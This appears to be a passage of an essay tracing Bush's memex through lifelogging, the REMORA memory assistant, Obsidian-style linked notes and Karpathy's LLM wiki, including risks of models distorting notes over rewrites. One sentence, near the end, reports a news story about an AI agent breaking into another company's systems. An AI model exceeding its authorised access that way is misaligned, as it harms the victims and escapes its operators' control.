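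The two critics also rejected the idea of saving things just in case. No system can record everything, so its designers have to choose what to record. Each new sensor makes the system more complicated, and a bigger archive is more work to maintain and search. The critics thought designers should start from the ways memory most often fails.

Some evidence suggests that people neglect even the digital things they save on purpose. When researchers asked people with large collections of digital mementos to pick out objects in their homes that held memories, less than 2 percent of their choices were digital. The question may have favoured things on shelves over files on a disk. The popularity of the MyLifeBits screensaver suggests that people enjoy old digital pictures once they are on display. The figure also doesn't measure how useful an old email might be.

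Bell and Gemmell's strongest argument was that the more a system logs, the more ways its owner has to find a half-forgotten file. The critique largely accepts this and recommends using metadata for search. However, it expresses doubt that people would search much, citing research in which better search tools were not consistently used more. It also notes that people ignore even an accurate record when they think they can remember without it.

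### Asking instead of searching

A more recent reply to the critics is that AI can search the recordings. In *REMORA*, Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier lifelogging left people to browse their recordings, whereas an assistant can answer a question.

The Lifelog Search Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2018, gives some idea of how well software finds things in a lifelog. *The State-of-the-Art in Lifelog Retrieval* (Tran, Bailer and colleagues, 2025) reviews the contests from 2022 to 2024. Teams searched one person's archive of 725,000 photos covering 18 months, along with data such as location and heart rate. In a "known-item" task, the organisers described a scene and added a detail every 30 seconds, to imitate someone slowly remembering more. Teams had five minutes to find a matching photo. In a question-answering task, they had three minutes to work out, for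 example, how often the owner visited an outdoor market in February 2020.

A team that solves a known-item task scores 100 − 50(*t*/*T*) − 10*w*, with a minimum of zero, where *t* is the time taken, *T* is the time limit and *w* is the number of wrong submissions. In 2024 the median time for a correct answer was 132 seconds. A team that took that long and made one wrong submission would score 100 − 22 − 10 = 68.

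On average, teams solved 78 percent of known-item tasks in 2022, 87 percent in 2023 and 68 percent in 2024. Tran and colleagues attribute the 2024 drop partly to teams entering several versions of the same system and partly to tasks with fewer correct photos. Teams answered 78 percent of the questions in both 2023 and 2024. They did much worse when they had to find every photo of something, such as the owner wearing a red football shirt. Average scores on these tasks in 2024 were below 23 out of 100.

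By then most systems relied on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a sentence or a photo so that software can compare the two. Users can therefore find an unlabelled photo by describing it, which removes much of the labelling that Bell had to do. Some of the 2024 systems also used language models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are far behind current ones, so these figures probably understate what software can now do.

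The teams were also at a disadvantage because they were searching a stranger's lifelog. In one task, the owner remembered a meeting in a boardroom that looked like the Starship Enterprise, followed by a taxi to a hotel in Bangkok. No team found the photo. The owner might have known roughly when the trip took place and started there. The contest measures only whether a team finds the photo, not whether seeing it brings back the meeting or whether the owner had any use for it.

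REMORA comes closer to a practical benefit. It records conversations on a phone or in a web browser with the speakers' consent, transcribes them, and picks out details such as names, appointments, instructions and where someone put an object. The user can ask a short question, such as what dose the doctor recommended, and get an answer along with the conversation it came from. If no record supports an answer, REMORA is supposed to decline to answer. Jawaid and colleagues consider this essential because people with poor memories cannot easily spot a plausible but made-up answer and may act on it.

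For this kind of help, the user only needs to know the dose, not relive anything. A reminder at the right moment would also help people remember what they intend to do, which the critics said lifelogging had neglected. A pilot study by Jawaid and colleagues suggested that giving people with memory loss short answers based on the records was feasible in controlled settings. Showing a benefit would take a longer trial that measured outcomes such as missed doses or how long people could live independently.

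### Privacy and forgetting

Jawaid and colleagues concluded that privacy limits the adoption of such assistants more than accuracy does, partly because the recordings contain other people's words. Deleting the recordings completely can also be difficult. An early version of REMORA spread its records across three databases, and if deletion failed in one, the software could still retrieve the memory. The developers moved everything into a single database to prevent this.

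The legal scholar Anita Allen warned that lifelogs could give governments a detailed record to search and could keep people dwelling on past misfortunes and mistakes. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, who studies internet governance, argued that forgetting helps people forgive and move on, and proposed giving digital information an expiry date. Bush's "privilege of forgetting" does not answer this argument, because the memex keeps the records its owner forgets. Bell and Gemmell replied to such worries that keeping a private record is different from publishing one. In Scientific American they suggested storing legally risky material in an offshore "Swiss data bank". This might keep the material from a court, but it would not help a friend who did not want to be recorded.

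Wearable cameras did not sell well, and Chow and Rissman report that the SenseCam's two commercial successors were off the market by 2016. Some newer devices record speech instead. In 2025 Amazon bought Bee, which makes a wristband that records conversations, and Meta bought Limitless, the maker of a recording pendant.

Microsoft's Recall feature similarly takes frequent snapshots of a Windows user's screen and lets the user search them by description. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 but postponed it after security researchers showed how easily an intruder could read the stored data. It released Recall in April 2025 with encryption, as an option that users have to turn on. The following month, the messaging service Signal began blocking Recall by default from capturing its chats. Without such a block, Recall on a friend's computer can record messages from people who have never used it.

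## Do linked-note programs deliver Bush's trails?

Users of linked-note programs write or paste in every note themselves and decide which ones to connect, so these programs cover the part of the memex that lifelogging left alone. Roam Research and Obsidian are two of the best known. According to the essayist JA Westenberg's *The Age of the Third Brain* (2026), Roam briefly had a cult following for its two-way links.

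Obsidian keeps each note as a plain text file in a folder on the user's computer. To link one note to another, the user types the second note's title between double square brackets. When the second note is open, the program can list the first as a backlink. In Obsidian's example, a note on the three laws of motion links to one on Isaac Newton, so the Newton note has a backlink to the laws. The program also lists "unlinked mentions", places where another note contains the title but no link.

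A user answering the question *How do backlinks work?* on Obsidian's forum pointed out that the program writes nothing into the Newton note. It works out the list of backlinks from the links in other notes, and switching the feature off removes the list. In the memex, by contrast, both items would carry the code. Backlinks were also less novel than Roam's admirers suggested, since Wikipedia has had a "What links here" page since the early 2000s.

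Obsidian's graph view draws every note as a circle and every link as a line. A note's circle gets bigger as more notes link to it.

### The Turkish bow in six notes

Suppose that Bush's researcher had used Obsidian to study why the Turkish bow beat the English one. He might have ended up with these notes:

| Note | What it holds | Links he types in it |
|---|---|---|
| Bows | The sketchy encyclopedia article | Crusades skirmishes |
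| Crusades skirmishes | The passage from a history | Elasticity |
| Elasticity | Extracts from a textbook | Physical constants |
| Physical constants | A table of figures for wood, horn and sinew | None |
| My analysis | His own reasoning about the materials | Elasticity, Physical constants |
| Why the Turkish bow won | The trail itself | The other five, in order |

He can make the first join in seconds by pasting in the encyclopedia article and typing the title of the history note in brackets. He can then get from either note to the other. Obsidian also accepts links to a single heading or block of text, which would help if the passage were in a long chapter. Search replaces Bush's code book, because he can find his analysis by searching for any unusual word he remembers from it. The software can also show him a connection he never made. If he used the word "elasticity" in a note on wagon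 springs, that note will appear among the unlinked mentions of his elasticity note.

However, these links do not form a trail. The elasticity note has backlinks from the history passage and from his analysis, and over the years it might gain a dozen more from notes on other subjects. The backlink list does not show which notes belonged to the question about bows, or which he read first. To record that, he has to type the sixth note himself as a numbered list. He can indent part of that list or start another one for the side trail into materials.

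Some notes happen to link to the next one on the trail, but nothing marks those links as the next step. The table of physical constants has no links of its own, so from there he has to go back to the list to find the next note. He could type "next" and "previous" links into every note, but he would have to correct them whenever he inserted something. Stories in MyLifeBits had a similar weakness. In the graph view, lines would connect the sixth note to the other five, but nothing would show which comes first.

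To share the trail, he also has to gather all six files, because the list's links lead nowhere without the other notes. Once his friend copies the files into his own folder, the links work again, and the program lists any of the friend's notes that link to them. If the friend already has a note called Elasticity, one of the two notes will need a new name. Obsidian accepts add-ons, so a programmer could automate much of this. The owner would still have to decide what belongs on the trail and in what order, as he would have with the memex.

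### What earlier programs could do

For decades, people had been building software to link personal notes. TextNet and NoteCards, two early hypertext systems, let users connect pieces of text freely. By 2011 there were dozens of products, which differed mainly in the structure they imposed. Mind-mapping programs arranged ideas as a tree, so each idea had a single parent. Concept-mapping programs let users connect any two ideas and label the connection. Others sorted notes into overlapping categories, or let users group related notes on a blank canvas and add structure later.

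A tree could not represent an idea that belonged in two places, and people got lost in a freely linked network, so TextNet combined the two by laying tables of contents over a network of text. Some programs could show the same note in several places without copying it.

These programs had devoted users but were never nearly as popular as word processors or spreadsheets. Most kept a separate file for each subject, and users often could not link items in different files. The programs also had no common format, so notes tended to stay in the program that made them. Obsidian deals with both problems fairly well. Any note in the folder can link to any other, and Obsidian uses simple, open file formats so that people can take their notes elsewhere.

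Of these programs, WorldBrain's browser extension, Memex, draws most plainly on Bush but is less concerned with linking. WorldBrain describes its name and functions as "heavily inspired" by his vision, though the extension mainly adopts the memex's storage, search and marginal notes. It searches the full text of web pages that the user has bookmarked or annotated, and it lets the user highlight passages, add notes and sort pages into lists. A list could hold the pages of a trail, but the features WorldBrain describes do not include a way to join one page to the next.

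### Notes that nobody reread

The technology journalist Casey Newton started using Roam and later Obsidian. In *Why note-taking apps don't make us smarter* (2023), published in his newsletter Platformer, he described collecting links around ideas such as "the internet enables information to travel too quickly". He also kept pages on people he had talked to and went back to his notes a few times a week, but the insights he was waiting for did not come.

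In *I Deleted My Second Brain* (2025), Westenberg described erasing 10,000 notes built up over seven years, including carefully linked concept maps, and feeling relieved. The habit of filing had changed how Westenberg read. "I started reading to extract," Westenberg wrote in a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025).

A year later Westenberg gave a simpler explanation, which was never having gone back through the notes. Saving things was easy enough to keep up, but reviewing and connecting them took more discipline than Westenberg could sustain, and the links multiplied until they were useless for finding anything. Two disappointed writers can't represent users in general, but Bell's team had much the same trouble with labels.

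### Karpathy's LLM wiki

In *LLM Wiki*, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) proposed giving this work to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that runs chatbots. An LLM wiki is a set of linked notes that a model writes and maintains from sources the wiki's owner chooses. Karpathy published the idea in April as a short document for people to paste into their own AI agents.

Karpathy contrasted the wiki with the usual way of asking a model about a pile of documents, in which software finds passages that seem relevant to the question and the model answers from those. Nothing is kept for the next question, so if an answer depends on five documents, they have to be found and combined every time. In a wiki, the model combines them once, when they are added, and saves the result.

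The owner puts articles, papers and other sources in a folder that the model may read but never change. The model writes its notes in a second folder, which the owner reads but rarely edits. A rules file, which Karpathy calls the schema, specifies how the model should lay out pages and what steps it should follow. Karpathy keeps the model open on one side of his screen and Obsidian on the other, so he can follow the links as the model writes them.

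He described three operations: adding a source, asking a question and checking the wiki. If Bush's researcher added an article on bows made of horn and sinew, the model would read it and discuss the main points with him. It would write a summary page and revise its pages on the Turkish bow, the longbow and elasticity, noting any disagreement with earlier sources. Finally, it would update an index with a one-line description of every page and add a dated entry to a log. Karpathy estimates that one source might change 10 to 15 pages. He prefers to add sources one at a time and read the changes as they happen, though he says people could add them in batches with less supervision.

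When the owner asks a question, the model uses the index to choose pages, reads them and answers with citations. The owner can save a good answer as a new page. If the researcher asked why peoples resist better weapons and saved the answer, he would have something like the general trail to which his friend in Bush's essay attached the trail on bows, except that the model would have chosen the pages.

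The owner also occasionally asks the model to check the wiki for contradictions, outdated claims, missing links and pages that nothing links to. Karpathy found that the index alone was enough for about 100 sources and a few hundred pages. A larger wiki would need a search program.

The log comes closest to keeping the order of an inquiry, because it lists each source and question as it came. But it covers every subject in the wiki, so someone would have to pick out the entries on bows to recover the trail.

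### Did Bush leave the maintenance unsolved?

Karpathy compared his wiki to the memex and wrote that the part Bush "couldn't solve was who does the maintenance". Bush's answer was that owners would make their own trails and professional trail blazers would make more. In his later essays he also wanted the memex to look for new trails by itself while its owner was away.

The memex of 1945 would also have needed less maintenance than a wiki does. Its trails permanently joined pages of microfilm that never changed. A trail could become less relevant, as Buckland argued, but it had no summaries to update. Much of the work Karpathy gives the model is needed only because his wiki has summaries.

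His claim is stronger if it is about effort. Bush assumed that people would enjoy making trails and keep doing it, and he did not say what would happen if they got bored. Karpathy thinks people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the value, which fits what happened to Westenberg's notes.

He also puts the cost of upkeep for an LLM wiki at "near zero", which is too low. *Build an LLM Wiki from First Principles*, a guide published in December (Iusztin, 2026), discusses the cost in tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, and the costs that come with a growing collection.

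### When the model rewrites the notes

Each time the model revises a page, it may drop an important qualification or add something false. The next revision starts from the revised page, so the model may build on an old mistake. A commenter on Karpathy's document, lidorshimoni, asked how to preserve the original nuance over many updates and keep invented claims from gradually becoming accepted fact.

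Karpathy's rule is that the model must not change the sources, so the owner can always go back and check them. Jay Shah, who has built a wiki on this pattern, also uses a small script to check whether each footnote on his pages cites a real source, as he explains in *Everyone Should Have a Personal AI Wiki* (2026). The script would catch an invented source, but someone or something would have to reread a real source to find out whether it supports the claim.

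Another commenter on Karpathy's document, hmbseaotter, has the model grade contradictions by seriousness when it adds a source. A serious one stops the process until the owner resolves it by hand. To save money, later checks cover only the pages that have changed and those directly linked with them. The commenter admits that these checks could miss a contradiction between two old, unlinked pages for a long time, and so occasionally checks the whole wiki.

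Neglect may do more harm to a wiki than any single mistake. In *Karpathy's LLM Wiki*, a blogger's summary of the debate, Aksel (2026) reports an argument by the newsletter writer Nate Jones. When an owner stops adding to a database, the missing material is easy to notice, but the summaries in a neglected wiki go out of date while their wording stays as confident as before. Jones would keep the facts in a database and have the model regenerate the wiki from it, so that nobody corrects the wiki directly. An owner who has kept all the sources could do much the same with Karpathy's design, but would have to pay for the model to read everything again.

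Aksel also describes a commenter's objection that the comparison with Bush is wrong because memex trails joined stable documents, while a wiki page keeps changing. The commenter proposes that the model write small notes that it may never alter, and put any synthesis in separate notes that cite them. This is a good criticism of the wiki pages. A trail might include a page on elasticity because of one sentence, which the model may later delete when it rewrites the page. The sources stay fixed, though, so a trail could run through them instead. Karpathy's wiki also keeps its version history, so a careful owner could recover the earlier version.

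Jones raised a different problem, which citations can't fix. If a colleague asks about a subject and the owner answers from the wiki, it is unclear whether the answer reflects the owner's understanding or the model's reading of the owner's sources. Bush's researcher had to notice for himself that the springiness of materials mattered, and he presumably understood bows better for it, while someone who finds the link already made may not absorb it.

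How much the owner loses probably depends on what the owner still does. Shah reads articles before adding them and leaves out the ones he does not like, so that the wiki holds "what I agree with". Reading them keeps him familiar with the contents, but leaving some out makes the wiki a poor place to find opposing views. Making links by hand did not guarantee understanding, since Newton and Westenberg both did it for years or months with little to show for it.

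### What users report

Newton's and Shah's accounts of their wikis are personal testimony. Neither timed his searches, counted the model's errors or compared the wiki with an ordinary search of the same documents. People who build such a wiki and then write about it are also likely to enjoy building it.

In *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, Newton called his wiki easily the most useful thing he had tried that year to improve his desk work. He started with everything Platformer had published since 2020, and a language model extracted the people, companies and ideas into linked pages. Each morning he saves some news stories, and a script determines where they belong. After just over a month he had more than 1,440 pages. The page on Meta had over 12,000 words and 1,300 links, which he admitted was of little practical use day to day.

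The wiki helped most with a complicated story about an AI agent that broke into another company's systems, where new facts came out every few days for weeks. Before writing or going on a podcast, he would read the wiki's page to refresh his memory and open the original sources to check that the model had not made anything up. He has also found story ideas in the wiki. On its home page he noticed a page about AI and Congress, found several recent stories there and pitched the subject for a podcast.

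This is a better result than Newton got from linking notes by hand in 2023, apparently because he no longer has to do the filing. But he found that the wiki needs "more or less constant maintenance". Pages grow too long and scripts break. He also had a second model rewrite much of the text because he found the first one's style almost unreadable. He disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which makes the model he used to build the wiki.

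Westenberg has also changed position on AI, and now presents it as the remedy for what went wrong with personal notes. In the earlier essay, Westenberg was sceptical of notes that people link and maintain themselves.

Users disagree about how many pages the simple index can handle. One critic Aksel quotes expected it to fail at 100 to 200 pages because the model could not read it all at once. Shah has a few hundred pages and still needs only the index. Another commenter on Karpathy's document, distorx, keeps about 7,500 notes using a purpose-built search database, but those notes mostly describe servers and software, and scripts write many of them.

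Newton judges a productivity tool by whether he is still using it years later. His wiki was a month old when he praised it, and he had already dropped several earlier systems. Shah's was nearly five months old. Shah had used it to review his investments and prepare for buying a house, and he reported that it brought back articles he had forgotten reading.
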